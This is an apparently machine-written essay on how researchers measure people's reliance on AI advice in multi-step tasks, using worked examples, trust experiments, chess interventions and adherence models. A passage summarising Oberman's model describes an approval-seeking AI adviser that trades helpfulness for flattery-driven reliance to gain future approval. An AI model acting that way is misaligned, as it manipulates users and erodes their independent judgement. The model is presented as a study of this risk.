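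The same distinction applies outside medicine. The protocol fits cases such as a teacher marking an essay before seeing an AI's suggested mark, or an editor checking a text before running it through an AI. A loan officer whose screen shows a credit score above the application, or someone who asks a chatbot what to do before forming a view, works differently. To study cases like the last two, researchers should randomly assign people to work with the AI as they normally would or without it. They can also include a group that answers first, to learn which kinds of advice people accept, but they shouldn't use that group's results to predict how much the AI will change decisions in ordinary use.

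## Repeated cases, linked steps and changing situations

A radiologist reads one scan after another, a fact-checker verifies a claim piece by piece, and a doctor adjusts a treatment every week. An answer given before advice means something different in each job, though researchers may call any of them "sequential".

The radiologist handles repeated cases. Each scan is separate, and only the radiologist changes from one to the next, by learning, tiring or coming to trust the AI. The fact-checker works through linked steps, because several smaller answers feed into one verdict, but nothing in the world changes between them. The doctor faces changing situations, and only the doctor's job is a multi-step task in the strict sense, because this week's dose affects the patient's condition next week.

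### The vocabulary of multi-step decisions

Decision theorists describe multi-step tasks with a few standard terms, illustrated here with a drive home. The state is the situation at one step, including everything that matters for what follows, such as the car's location, the time, the traffic ahead and the fuel in the tank. An action is what the driver does in that state, such as turning onto the ring road. A policy is a rule for which action the driver takes in each state. It can be random, as with a driver who takes the ring road four evenings in five. The unassisted policy is the one the driver would follow without a navigation app. A trajectory is the series of states and actions on one drive.

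The value function gives the expected total result from a given state onward if the driver follows a stated policy. Suppose the result is travel time, and a bridge on the ring road is congested on half of all evenings. From the start of the ring road, the drive home takes 20 minutes if the bridge is clear and 40 if it isn't. A driver who always stays on the ring road has an expected travel time of 30 minutes. Another driver leaves it at the first sign of a queue and gets home in 28 minutes on congested evenings, so their expected travel time is 24 minutes.

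If the route through town takes 27 minutes, the advice "join the ring road" is bad for the first driver and good for the second, because its quality depends on what the driver does afterwards. In a set of separate questions, each answer is right or wrong whatever the person says next.

### Trust carried from case to case

When cases are separate, the main complication is that people change. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) studied this by adding a third stage to the usual trial. Participants made a decision, revised it after seeing the AI's prediction and confidence, then learnt the correct answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

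Each participant worked through 30 problems. Laypeople answered two-option science questions, and doctors diagnosed fictitious patients from their age, gender and symptoms. Working alone, the laypeople were right 67 per cent of the time and the doctors 74 per cent. The researchers simulated the AI to control its accuracy. One version was right 71 per cent of the time and had accurate confidence ratings. Another, which only laypeople used, was overconfident and right 64 per cent of the time.

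People who reported more trust after one problem were more likely to switch to the AI's answer on the next. The correlation between trust and the switch rate ranged from 0.80 to 0.95 across the three set-ups. These correlations use average switch rates at each level of trust, so trust would predict a single decision much less accurately. Doctors accepted 26 per cent of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8 per cent when it was lower. They rejected 68 per cent of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low (a RAIR of 0.32) and 40 per cent otherwise (a RAIR of 0.60).

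The researchers didn't assign trust at random, so the correlation doesn't prove that trust caused the difference. For example, a confident doctor may both distrust the AI and reject its advice. People with generally low trust also contributed more of the low-trust cases, so the comparison is partly between different people.

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence because the researchers randomised the adviser's record. Participants answered 30 questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with a language model and answered again. In the first four conversations, the researchers had the model argue for the correct answer every time, half the time or never. They used the fifth to measure how this record affected participants' willingness to follow the model.

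When participants learnt the correct answer after each conversation, they followed the model with a perfect record 67 per cent of the time and the model with no correct answers 21 per cent of the time. Without that feedback, the figures were 38 and 48 per cent, with no reliable difference between them. The strong link between trust and reliance in *Adjust for Trust* may therefore depend on the feedback given after every problem. Radiologists and loan officers often learn whether they were right only months later, or never.

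People's stated trust may hardly change even when they get feedback. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *The Belief Update Gate*, reanalysed 7,200 trials in which 240 people saw an AI's answer, chose whether to use it, learnt whether it was right, and estimated how likely it was to be right in future. In 67.3 per cent of trials, the estimate didn't change. People may still have learnt something in those trials. Suppose someone believes that the AI is right 70 per cent of the time and gives this belief the weight of ten earlier cases. By the standard rule for updating, one more success should raise the estimate to 8 ÷ 11, or 73 per cent, but a person who rounds to the nearest ten would still say 70.

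### Adapting the AI to the person's trust

Srinivasan and Thomason also tested whether an AI could correct for very high or low trust. When a participant's trust was below 5, the AI added an explanation supporting its answer. When trust was above 8, it gave reasons why its answer might be wrong. They tested the two interventions separately and together, and randomly assigned each participant to only one condition because experience of one could affect behaviour in the next.

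Both measures helped in the moments they targeted. Always giving supporting explanations worked less well and made doctors less accurate. A compulsory ten-second pause before the final decision also reduced over-reliance when trust was high, but showing "The AI is thinking" for ten seconds before the advice made little difference when trust was low.

In a further experiment, laypeople received advice from Llama 3.1, a real language model, with 30 participants in each condition.

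| Trust before the problem | Result | Ordinary advice | Advice adapted to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 5 | Correct advice rejected | 65.1% | 44.4% |
| Above 8 | Wrong advice accepted | 56.4% | 42.4% |
| Below 5 or above 8 | Final decision right | 58.4% | 67.8% |

These comparisons are less reliable than random assignment would normally make them, because an explanation on the fifth problem can change a person's trust before the sixth. The two groups' low-trust moments may therefore involve different kinds of people and problems. Comparing the groups over all their disagreements reduces this difficulty. In the earlier experiments, the warnings helped less on that comparison, and the researchers tested for statistical significance only within the low-trust or high-trust moments.

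The revise-after-advice protocol can still measure how people respond to each recommendation in repeated cases. But the AI's advice on earlier cases may influence people's initial answers on later ones, as in the dengue experiment. Jones and colleagues avoided this by collecting all 30 initial answers before the first conversation. Researchers who collect initial answers one case at a time can report early and late cases separately, and use a no-AI group to check whether people's unaided judgement has changed.

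### Checking a claim in three steps

In *Fine-Grained Appropriate Reliance*, He, Hemmer and colleagues (2025) examined linked steps by asking 233 people to check ten claims against Wikipedia documents. An AI system split each claim into three smaller ones. For a claim about the General Agreement on Trade in Services, the questions were whether it is a treaty, whether its purpose is to extend the trading system to services, and whether all members of the World Trade Organization belong to it. The AI's final verdict was right on seven of the ten claims.

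All participants gave an initial verdict, saw the AI's verdict, and could then revise their own. In two conditions, they judged the claim as a whole. In the other two, they first judged its three parts, and one of these groups also rated how useful each document was.

| First stage | AI advice | Final accuracy | RAIR | RSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole claim | Verdict only | 71% | 0.60 | 0.73 |
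| Whole claim | Verdict and steps | 67% | 0.54 | 0.47 |
| Three parts | Verdict and steps | 66% | 0.48 | 0.65 |
| Three parts, rating documents | Verdict and steps | 62% | 0.52 | 0.46 |

The simplest procedure gave the most accurate results. The differences in accuracy and RSR were statistically significant, while those in RAIR could be due to chance. RSR is a rough measure here, though, because the AI was wrong on only three claims.

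He and colleagues conclude that working through the steps can help when the AI is misleading, but their results for individual claims offer only limited support. On the three claims that the AI got wrong, people who judged the parts were right 34 per cent of the time on average, the same as those who judged the whole claim and saw only the AI's verdict. They did better than that group on one claim (26 against 9 per cent) and worse on another (15 against 33 per cent). People who saw the AI's steps without first working through the parts themselves were right less often, at 24 per cent on average. Working through the parts may therefore offset some of the harm from showing the AI's reasoning, but showing only the verdict worked equally well.

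The researchers also looked at whether people who handled the steps well made better use of the final advice. To measure how well people handled the steps, they used the accuracy of the answers people gave to the three parts before seeing any of the AI's answers. They call this "appropriate reliance at intermediate steps", but it measures how well people worked alone.

People who answered the parts more accurately also tended to have more accurate final verdicts (a correlation of 0.48) and a higher RAIR (a correlation of 0.27). Accuracy on the parts had no detectable link with RSR (0.09) or the switch rate (0.11). The half of participants who did better on the parts got 70 per cent of final verdicts right, and the other half got 58 per cent. Careful readers would probably do better on both the parts and the whole, so these results don't show that improving people's answers to the parts would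 improve their use of the advice.

When steps are linked, the protocol can measure reliance on the final verdict in the usual way. To measure reliance on a part, researchers would need to show the AI's answer to that part and let the person revise their own. They shouldn't add the scores for the parts to the score for the verdict, because that could count the same mistake twice. A wrong answer on one part may also leave the verdict correct, since a checker who spots only one of a claim's two false parts can still judge the claim false.

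The parts in this experiment were largely independent, and He and colleagues leave dependent steps to future research. For example, a fact-checker might first have to decide which of two people with the same name a claim is about, and then look up that person's career. A wrong first answer would lead the fact-checker to the wrong documents, so the task would involve changing situations.

### When each choice changes the next situation

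Suppose a driver plans to go through town but joins the ring road after seeing the app's advice. A researcher can record this as a switch. At the next junction, the driver again says where they would turn before seeing the app's suggestion. This answer may accurately show how they would choose on the ring road without advice. But without the app, they would now be in the middle of town, at a junction they never reached in the experiment.

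Each initial answer therefore shows what the person would do next in a state that earlier advice helped to create, so a series of these answers is not the trajectory they would have followed alone. The protocol can still measure how often people follow advice in the states they reach, and whether they follow it more in some states than in others. But scores for single steps can lead to the wrong conclusion about whether a switch improved the whole drive.

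Some experiments on tasks like this don't ask for initial answers. In *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (2025), 1,600 people played a game about containing wildfires, where the AI limited the actions they could choose from.

### Reliance as part of the state

Even a series of separate questions becomes a multi-step task if the AI's messages affect how much the person relies on it later. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026) models this mathematically. The paper addresses the idea that an AI that can only give advice must be safe because people can always ignore the advice.

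In the model, reliance is the probability that a person does what the adviser recommends in a given round. Otherwise, they do what they would have done anyway. This leaves out a third response, in which a driver infers from the app's suggestion that there must be traffic ahead and chooses another route. Reliance changes from round to round:

next reliance = (1 − decay) × reliance + boost × (1 − reliance)

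The boost depends on the message. Flattery, for example, might have a large boost. With no decay and a boost of 0.1, reliance of 0.5 rises to 0.55, but reliance of 0.9 rises only to 0.91 because it is already closer to the maximum.

Oberman also assumes that the adviser can recommend anything the person could have done alone, so greater reliance never restricts the adviser. Finally, the adviser's reward is the person's approval, and people who rely on the adviser more give higher approval. In each round, the adviser can give the most helpful answer or a slightly less helpful one that builds reliance. The second earns less approval now but more in every later round.

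Oberman proves that a developer cannot guarantee that advice will do little harm just by measuring people's reliance once, before release, and finding it low. The guarantee must also account for how much the adviser values future approval. For any starting level short of complete reliance, and any limit on harm short of total loss, a patient enough adviser will eventually exceed the limit.

The proof uses a person who chooses between a hard task that they value and an easy one that they don't. Alone, they would always choose the hard task, but the adviser pushes them towards the easy one. The share of value they lose then equals their reliance. Suppose that reliance starts at zero and doesn't decay, and that full reliance would add one unit of approval per round. Each message that builds reliance has a boost of 0.01 and loses the adviser 0.1 units of approval. If approval in the next round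 is worth 95 per cent as much to the adviser as approval now, its best strategy is to build reliance until it reaches at least 47 per cent. If the figure is 99 per cent, reliance reaches at least 90 per cent, but a measurement at the start would show zero in both cases.

The adviser's best strategy can also depend on the length of the relationship. Suppose reliance returns to zero at the start of each session, and the adviser values each round at 95 per cent of the one before. By sending a message that builds reliance in the first round, the adviser loses 0.1 immediately but gains 0.01 in approval in every later round. In a session of 15 rounds, the extra approval is worth 0.097 after discounting, slightly less than the loss. In a session of 16 rounds, it is worth 0.102. One extra round therefore changes the adviser's best strategy from never building reliance to building it. The harm at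 this threshold is tiny, since the adviser would send only one such message per session and reliance would reach just 1 per cent.

Low reliance doesn't necessarily prevent large losses when situations change. In another of Oberman's examples, one bad outcome is permanent, and the adviser recommends it in every round. If reliance stays at 5 per cent, the person has a 92 per cent chance of ending up there within 50 rounds. In 50 separate cases, the same reliance would affect only two or three.

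These results are theorems about a model. Oberman collected no behavioural data and calls the equation for reliance a deliberate caricature. Steyvers and Mayer (2025), in *When not to help*, assume instead that people pay less attention to an adviser whose advice they didn't need. In their simulation, the advice was always correct, but 85 per cent of decisions were correct when the AI always gave it, against 91 per cent when the AI gave it selectively. They had no behavioural data either. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, reliance tended to start high and fall when people saw evidence of mistakes, rather than grow with good advice. However, five conversations are too few to rule out a habit that takes months to form.

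Researchers could use the revise-after-advice protocol to test such models by measuring the switch rate at intervals over a long period. The initial answers would also show when advice was redundant, which is information that Steyvers and Mayer's model requires. But the protocol might prevent the dependence it was meant to measure. In Oberman's everyday example, a driver gradually stops checking whether the app's directions are right and, a year later, can't find the way alone. A driver who had to choose a route before seeing each suggestion would keep practising.

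## Why revision scores fail when choices change later situations

A driver who follows an app's advice at one junction faces different choices at the next than if they had ignored it. This undermines most scores that researchers calculate from initial and final answers, even in a task with only two choices.

### A two-step example

Suppose a player walks through a landscape and scores points only at the end. At a fork, they can go left or right. The left path leads to a hill, which they can climb or walk around. The right path leads to a river, which they can wade through or cross by an old bridge.

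| First choice | Second choice | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Left | Climb the hill | 6 |
| Left | Walk around the hill | 7 |
| Right | Wade across the river | 2 |
| Right | Use the bridge | 10 |

Without advice, this player would go left and climb the hill, scoring 6 points. If they reached the river, they would wade across because the bridge looks unsafe. At each decision, the AI recommends the choice that leads to the most points if the player continues well. It recommends going right at the fork, using the bridge at the river and walking around the hill.

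In a revise-after-advice trial, the player says they would go left, sees the AI's recommendation, and switches to right. At the river, they say they would wade, see the AI recommend the bridge, and wade anyway. They finish with 2 points.

A researcher who scores each step separately will find that the player corrected one of two wrong initial answers, so their RAIR (share of wrong initial answers corrected when the AI was right) is 0.5. By that measure the player made middling use of good advice, but they scored 2 points, 4 fewer than they would have scored alone. If they had also accepted the advice to use the bridge, they would have scored 10, 4 more than alone.

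| Response to the advice | RAIR | Points | Effect of the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects both recommendations | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Goes left, then accepts advice to walk around the hill | 0.5 | 7 | +1 |
| Accepts advice to go right, then wades | 0.5 | 2 | −4 |
| Accepts both recommendations | 1 | 10 | +4 |

Two players with the same RAIR can finish five points apart, and a player who ignores all of the AI's advice scores higher than one who accepts half of it. The AI makes no mistakes in this example, so bad advice doesn't explain the lower score.

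### Initial answers from situations that advice created

A player who says they would wade is honestly describing what they would do at the river, but without the AI, they would have been at the hill.

A researcher might use the two initial answers to judge how well the player does alone. Saying "left" loses the player 3 points, because the best result on the left is 7 and the best on the right is 10. Saying "wade" loses another 8, which suggests that the player would fall 11 points short of the best possible result without advice. But on their own path, the player would lose only 4 points, 3 at the fork and 1 at the hill. The estimate of 11 includes the wading mistake, which the player would never have had the chance to make alone, and omits the mistake at the hill.

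The error can also go the other way. If an AI steers a doctor towards a simple treatment, the remaining decisions are easy, and the doctor's initial answers to them may be nearly perfect. The doctor would then appear to need less help than they would have needed with the treatment they first had in mind.

### A revision has no fixed worth

Switching from left to right lowered the score by 4 points for the player who then waded and raised it by 4 for the player who used the bridge. Whether the switch was a good decision depends on what the player would do at the river. A more detailed answer key wouldn't help, because the right answer at the fork differs from player to player.

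*Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (2024) deals with a similar problem in treating sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. In its two-step example, an AI and a clinician both make decisions about a patient. The paper compares the treatment the patient received with an alternative, sometimes keeping the later decisions as they were and sometimes letting the AI and the clinician respond to the alternative as they naturally would have. The results can differ because a treatment affects the patient both directly and through the decisions that follow.

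A companion paper, *Agent-Specific Effects* (2023), uses a simulated sepsis task to calculate how much of an action's effect passes through the clinician's later decisions and how much through the AI's, at different levels of trust. It leaves the study of people whose behaviour changes over time to future research. That is a serious gap for studies of advice, since people's trust in an AI may change during a task.

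### Researchers see only one branch

On a standalone question, a researcher can mark a person's initial answer correct or incorrect even if the person abandoned it. But when the player switches from left to right, no one finds out how going left would have turned out. This difficulty is easy to miss in the table of points because the table lists the results of every route. In a hospital, researchers see how the patient responds to the treatment the doctor gave, and have to estimate what would have happened under the doctor's original choice.

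Sending the player back to the fork would not reveal it either, because they have already seen the river and the AI's advice about the bridge. Similarly, a doctor who starts again with a simulated patient in the same condition still remembers the first attempt.

### Different choices bring different advice

The AI's advice can gain a player 8 points at the river but only 1 at the hill. If players accept the advice more often at the river, that may be because the decision there looks more important. A difference in second-step switch rates between players who took different paths is therefore weak evidence of who relies on the AI more, even if they all used the same AI.

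Parakh and Feigh (2026) encountered this problem in an experiment with a naval battle game, reported in *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback*. They recruited 30 people and analysed data from 26. Each participant commanded five aircraft and had two AI advisers. One recommended how many aircraft should defend the participant's carrier, and the other how many should attack the enemy's. Participants made a decision every minute for up to seven minutes and learnt their final score when the game ended. They played two practice games, then six that counted.

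The researchers had trained the advisers through repeated play without a human commander, and the advice was not always good. The defence adviser tended to recommend sending aircraft immediately and in groups, but participants scored higher when they sent defenders late and a few at a time. The timing of attacks mattered less.

After a bad game, participants often changed the timing that mattered less. Among those who kept the same overall strategy from one game to the next, many who had attacked early switched to attacking late after a bad result. This switch was less common after a good result, and the difference was statistically significant. Participants also chose more cautious strategies after very bad results than after very good ones, but the researchers found no reliable difference when they included milder wins and losses.

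Parakh and Feigh conclude that participants blamed the wrong decisions, and the wrong adviser, for their losses. They suggest that participants may have associated losing with too little defence and so held back their attackers. Much like a researcher, participants had to work out which decisions in a series had caused the result.

Parakh and Feigh point out a weakness in their evidence for this conclusion. They judged participants against the series of recommendations the advisers made when playing without a human. Once a participant departed from that series, the game moved into a different state and the advisers made different recommendations, so some participants never saw the advice they were judged against. Someone who appeared to correct the wrong decision may have been responding sensibly to the advice they did see. Also, the strategy treated as best was only the one that worked best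 in the games people played, so a better one may exist.

The game used the concurrent protocol. Recording initial answers would have shown what each participant planned to do in each state, but participants would still have reached different states and received different advice.

### Asking at every step changes the task

Commanders in the naval game had 30 seconds to make each decision while the battle continued. Entering an initial answer as well would have left them less time to look at the enemy's positions or consider the advice. In a game without a time limit, the extra question would interfere less, but it could still make people think more carefully than usual about every move.

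Asking for an answer at each step can also interrupt a plan. A driver who knows the way home may think of the next four turns as one decision. If a researcher asks for an answer at each junction, and an app comments on it, the driver has to justify four separate decisions. They may abandon a sensible route halfway because each turn looks doubtful by itself, or start planning only one turn ahead because they know they will be asked again.

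Researchers can reduce the interruption by asking for initial answers only at a few randomly chosen steps. They then have fewer answers to analyse, and participants may still plan differently because they know a question could come at any time.

### Adding up the value of each revision

Initial and final answers can still reveal the effect of advice on a multi-step task if researchers score them differently. They need to score each action by the result it would lead to if the person received no further advice. Then, at every step, they subtract the value of the initial action from the value of the final one:

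total effect of advice = sum over all steps of (value of final action − value of initial action)

The table applies this to the player at the fork, who would score 6 alone after going left and 2 alone after going right.

| Decision | Initial action | Final action | Difference in value |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the fork | Left (6) | Right (2) | −4 |
| At the river, advice rejected | Wade (2) | Wade (2) | 0 |
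| At the river, advice accepted | Wade (2) | Bridge (10) | +8 |

The total is −4 + 0 = −4 for the player who rejects the second recommendation and −4 + 8 = +4 for one who accepts it. Both totals match the true effect of the advice.

The sum works because it tracks how many points the player can expect to score from their current position if they continue alone. This expected score starts at 6, drops to 2 when the player goes right, and ends at either 2 or 10. However many steps there are, its changes must add up to the final score minus the 6 points the player would have got without advice.

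This applies a result from reinforcement learning, the study of how programs learn by trial and error. In *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, Kakade and Langford (2002) proved what researchers now call the performance difference lemma. The advantage of an action is the value of taking it and then following a given policy, minus the value of following that policy from the start. According to the lemma, the difference in overall results between an old policy and a new one depends on the average advantage of the new policy's actions, measured with the old policy's values, in the states the new policy reaches.

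Kakade and Langford state the lemma for tasks with no fixed end, in which later rewards count for less. According to *Policy Optimization via Adv2* (2023), versions for tasks with a fixed number of steps are very common. *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (2026) gives one that compares the two policies' actions directly in each state, which is the form that suits initial and final answers. If the unassisted policy is the old one and the person's behaviour with advice is the new one, the lemma becomes:

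expected result with advice − expected result without advice = expected sum of [Q(state, final action) − Q(state, initial action)]

Here Q is the expected result of taking an action in a state and then continuing without advice. The states are those the person reaches with advice. None of these papers is about people revising their answers, so applying the lemma here is an inference from the mathematics, and no experiment has yet tested whether it works well in practice.

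The formula also covers people who use the AI's advice to form a different plan, rather than keeping their own answer or copying the AI's. Oberman's model leaves out this response. With the formula, the researcher can enter the value of whichever action the person chooses.

### Why the best possible continuation gives the wrong total

Researchers often have a strong program that can estimate the best result available after each action. Scoring revisions with these estimates does not measure the effect of the advice.

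With the best possible continuation, going right is worth 10 points and going left is worth 7, so switching from left to right at the fork scores +3. If the player then wades, the second step scores 0 and the total is +3, although the advice left the player 4 points worse off. If the player uses the bridge, the second step scores +8 and the total is +11, although the advice left the player only 4 points better off.

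The estimates are correct, and a researcher could use them to calculate how far the player fell short of 10. But to measure the effect of advice, the researcher has to compare what the player did with what they would have done alone, which requires values that account for the player's later mistakes.

Heydari makes a related point about comparing ways of organising work with AI. Each alternative must produce its own series of states, because judging them all in the states created by one leaves out part of the difference between them. The sum of revisions avoids this problem, even though it uses only states from the assisted path, because the unassisted values include what would have happened on the other path. For example, the 6 points for going left include the effect of the hill, which the player never saw.

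Researchers can also divide the effect between the steps in more than one correct way. Suppose the player accepts both recommendations and would also have accepted the advice at the hill. The lemma works in reverse, using the states on the unassisted path and the values that apply when the player gets advice. Going right is then worth 10 and going left is worth 7, a gain of 3 at the fork. At the hill, walking around is worth 7 and climbing is worth 6, a gain of 1. The total is again 4, but the advice at the fork now gains 3 points instead of losing 4. A researcher can report a total effect without qualification, but a figure for a single recommendation makes sense only if the researcher also states what the person was expected to do afterwards.

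### What the sum requires

The initial answers must follow the unassisted policy, meaning what the person would do without advice at this step or any later one. This is stricter than the assumption for standalone questions. A player might say "right" at the fork because they expect help at the river, although they would go left if they had to continue alone. The researcher then records no revision at the fork. If the player then accepts the advice about the bridge, the sum is +8 instead of the true +4. If they wade, it is 0 instead of −4. Researchers could ask people what they would do without any further help, but people may not answer such a hypothetical question accurately.

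Using the AI can also change how people behave without it. Heydari describes a field experiment in which students did better while they had an ordinary GPT-4 interface, but worse than a control group once they lost it. If a researcher had collected initial answers from those students late in the experiment, the answers would have shown what the students could do alone after using the AI, not what they could have done if they had never used it.

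Random choices are less of a problem. Suppose the player would go left four times in five when alone and right otherwise, and would always wade at the river. Their expected result without advice is 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 2 = 5.2. If the AI sends them right and they wade, the advice lowers their result by 3.2 points on average. A single trial gives −4 if their initial answer is "left" and 0 if it is "right", which also averages −3.2. The sum is correct only on average, so researchers need many trials and shouldn't treat the figure from a single run by one person as exact.

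The researcher must also know the value function of the unassisted policy, or have a good estimate of it. Suppose they estimate from other players that someone playing unassisted from the river scores 5 on average, because some of those players use the bridge. They would then calculate that going right lowered this player's score by 1 point instead of 4.

Comparing the average final scores of people with AI and a no-AI group measures the total effect of the advice directly, with fewer assumptions than the sum. The sum is mainly useful for finding where in the task the advice helped or did harm. If the sum differs from the gap between the groups by more than chance would explain, something is wrong with the initial answers, the estimated values or the description of the state.

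The description of a state must include the person's plan and memory if these affect what they do next. Two players at the same river are in different states if one knows the bridge is safe and the other doesn't trust it. Players who know it is safe might go right without being told to, and they would score 10. If the researcher used these players' results to estimate the value of going right, the switch at the fork would seem to gain 4 points. But the switch loses 4 points for a player who was sent right by the AI and doesn't trust the bridge.

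### Chess moves for players who make mistakes

Narayanan, Panjwani and colleagues (2026) show in *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions* that researchers can estimate human values in at least one complicated task, chess. They studied whether an AI should give a player the best move or one that the player can follow up successfully.

They trained a neural network on 256 million positions from Lichess, an online chess site. The network takes a position and a player's rating, which measures playing strength. It predicts the player's next move and their chances of winning, drawing or losing if both sides keep playing like humans at that level. These two predictions approximate the unassisted policy and its value function.

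For each position, the researchers compared three moves. The first was the move the human played. The second was the choice of Stockfish, a chess program much stronger than any human, which assumes excellent play from then on. The third, which they call Valuemax, was the move with the highest predicted result for a human at the player's level.

If the AI intervenes only once in a game, every other revision in the sum is zero. The intervention's effect is then the value of the new move minus the value of letting the player choose, assuming in both cases that the human plays the rest of the game. Narayanan and colleagues use this quantity to choose the move and when to intervene. In the walking game, an AI that could intervene once and chose this way would leave the player alone at the fork, then send them around the hill, for 7 points. An AI that sent them right and then left them alone would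 reduce their score to 2.

The researchers first tested single interventions by simulation. They took 100,000 positions at each of five ratings from 800 to 2400, made one of the three moves, and had their network play out the rest of the game 64 times. Valuemax's moves won more often than Stockfish's at every rating. The advantage was over 2 per cent for players rated 800 but about 0.3 per cent for those rated 2400, who make fewer of the mistakes that Valuemax takes into account.

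They then simulated whole games in which the AI intervened whenever the expected improvement exceeded a set threshold. For players rated 800, Valuemax did better than Stockfish even when the AI made up to half of the moves. For players rated 2400, it did better only when the AI made up to about 5 per cent of moves. With more frequent interventions, Stockfish was better at every level.

In the walking game, a player who gets help at every step can go right and use the bridge, for 10 points. An AI that assumes they will have no further help won't send them right, so they finish with 7. The values for a person playing alone correctly measure the effect of advice already given, but they are not always the best guide to what to recommend when more advice will follow.

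The simulations used the same network to choose Valuemax's moves and to play the rest of the game, so they favoured Valuemax if the network misjudged how people play. Narayanan and colleagues therefore also ran an experiment with 20 players from local chess clubs, whose standardised ratings ranged from 800 to 2400. Each player completed 30 games, ten for each kind of move, for a total of 600. Each game started from the position just after the move, and the player continued against the network. Both sides had three minutes plus two seconds per move.

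Players rated below 2000 won significantly more often after a Valuemax move than after either of the other two. At the lowest level, the differences were more than 35 per cent. The strongest players did equally well after Valuemax and Stockfish moves, although the network had predicted an advantage for Valuemax of at least 20 per cent at every level. The network seems to have underestimated how well strong players could follow up Stockfish's moves.

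These differences are much larger than people would see in ordinary games. The researchers chose 100 positions in which the network predicted that Valuemax would be at least 20 per cent better than both Stockfish and a typical human move. They explain that detecting the differences they expected in a random sample of positions could have required tens of thousands of games. The experiment therefore supports the idea that the best move for an expert can be a bad one for a weaker player, but it doesn't measure how often this happens.

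The researchers also imposed the moves instead of recommending them. Players gave no initial answer, could not reject the move and received no explanation of it. This kept differences in acceptance rates from affecting the comparison between moves. But a player who understands the idea behind a recommendation and decides to follow it may continue better than one who has to take over after an unexplained move. Explanations might help most with Stockfish's moves, since their advantage often depends on the moves that follow.

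The network's description of the state also leaves out some of this, because it includes the current board and the player's rating but no earlier positions. Someone who has spent three moves preparing an attack will probably play the next move differently from someone who has just been given the same board. This omission may matter less in an experiment with imposed moves, which always begins with an unfamiliar position, than in a full game with advice.

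### Advice that people will only partly follow

In chess, an AI that recommends moves must account for what the player will do afterwards and the chance that they will ignore the next recommendation. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet study this mathematically in *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice* (2022). They assume that in each state a person follows the AI with a fixed probability, called the adherence level, and otherwise does what they would have done alone.

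The table applies this model to the walking game. It shows the average number of points if the AI recommends going right at the fork, and if it recommends going left. In both cases, the AI recommends the better action at the second step.

| Chance of following each recommendation | AI recommends right | AI recommends left |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6.00 | 6.00 |
| 20% | 5.68 | 6.20 |
| 40% | 5.92 | 6.40 |
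| 60% | 6.72 | 6.60 |
| 80% | 8.08 | 6.80 |
| 100% | 10.00 | 7.00 |

If players follow 20 per cent of the advice, for example, one in five goes right, and only one in five of those then uses the bridge. Recommending right does more harm than good when adherence is below 43 per cent, and it is the better recommendation only when adherence is above 57 per cent.

In a multi-step task, unlike on a standalone two-option question, someone who follows the AI at random can do worse than both the person alone and the AI alone. For example, players who follow 20 per cent of its recommendations average 5.68 points, which is below both of those scores.

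Grand-Clément and Pauphilet give an example with five states in which following nearly all the advice can be worse than following none. A doctor might follow advice to start a new treatment but then manage it badly because it is unfamiliar. With one set of numbers, the doctor's usual practice is worth 0.5 and following all the advice is worth 0.55. By their formula, following 90 per cent of the advice is worth only 0.455, and following half is worth 0.275. The advice helps only if the doctor follows more than 95 per cent of it.

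They also prove that for any level of adherence between 0 and 100 per cent, and any size of loss, there is a task in which advice that would be best if people always followed it makes them worse off by at least that much. This result describes the worst possible tasks and doesn't mean that such losses are common.

Partial adherence can also help. In another version of the five-state example, neither the doctor's practice nor the AI's advice is the best available policy, and a mixture of the two does better than either. In that case, even someone who follows the advice at random can achieve complementarity. Complementarity is impossible if either the person's policy or the AI's is already the best possible for the task.

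Kakade and Langford studied similar mixtures as a way to change a program's behaviour gradually. They noted that the effect of a small change depends on the states the old policy visits, while that of a complete change depends on the states the new policy visits. In the walking game, advice to go right lowers the average score by about 0.03 if people follow it 1 per cent of the time. A researcher who scaled this up would predict that following it every time would lower the score by 3 points, but it would actually raise the score by 4. A pilot study in which people rarely follow the advice can therefore be a poor guide to what will happen if they come to rely on it.

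Grand-Clément and Pauphilet show that designers can efficiently calculate the best recommendations if they know how often people will follow advice and what they will do otherwise. The same recommendations are still best if a person follows advice at least that often but ignores it at the worst moments. In the five-state example, when people follow advice too rarely, the best recommendation is to continue with usual practice.

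Real people are selective about which advice they ignore. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet cite a field experiment in which merchants at a car-parts retailer overrode a decision tool's recommendations 71 per cent of the time. These overrides reduced profitability by 5.8 per cent overall but increased it for products with growing sales, probably because the merchants knew things about newer products that the tool didn't. In another study, Alibaba changed the box sizes it recommended for orders where warehouse workers seemed likely to reject the original suggestion. Workers then departed from the recommendations 19 per cent less often, and packing took 4.5 per cent less time.

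A revise-after-advice experiment can provide the information this approach needs, since revisions show how often people follow advice and initial answers show what they would do otherwise. But an overall switch rate isn't enough. Suppose players accept the advice to go right 80 per cent of the time, the advice to use the bridge 20 per cent of the time, and the advice to walk around the hill half the time. Overall, they accept 53 per cent of the recommendations they receive. If they accepted each recommendation at that same rate, they would average about 6.4 points. Instead they average 4.2, because they usually follow the advice that takes them to the river but then usually reject the advice to use the bridge, which they need to follow to make going there worthwhile.

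## Randomising advice across whole tasks and single steps

The simplest way to learn whether advice helps in a multi-step task is to randomly assign runs to have advice or no advice, then compare the average final results. A run is one full attempt at the task, such as a drive home or a game. The difference between the averages is the total effect of the advice, including what happens in situations that people reach only because of it.

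However, the difference doesn't show where the advice helped or did harm. In the previous section, some players usually accepted the advice to go to the river but rarely the advice to use the bridge. They averaged about 4.2 points with advice and 6 without. A researcher with only the final scores would know that the advice lowered the average score by about 1.8 points, but not that players would have scored slightly higher with advice than without it if half of those at the river had used the bridge.

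Researchers must also choose between randomising people and randomising runs. If the same person plays some runs with advice and others without, differences in skill between people matter less, so the experiment needs fewer participants. But people may learn from the advice and do better in later runs without it, which makes the advice look less useful than it is. Keeping each person in one group avoids this.

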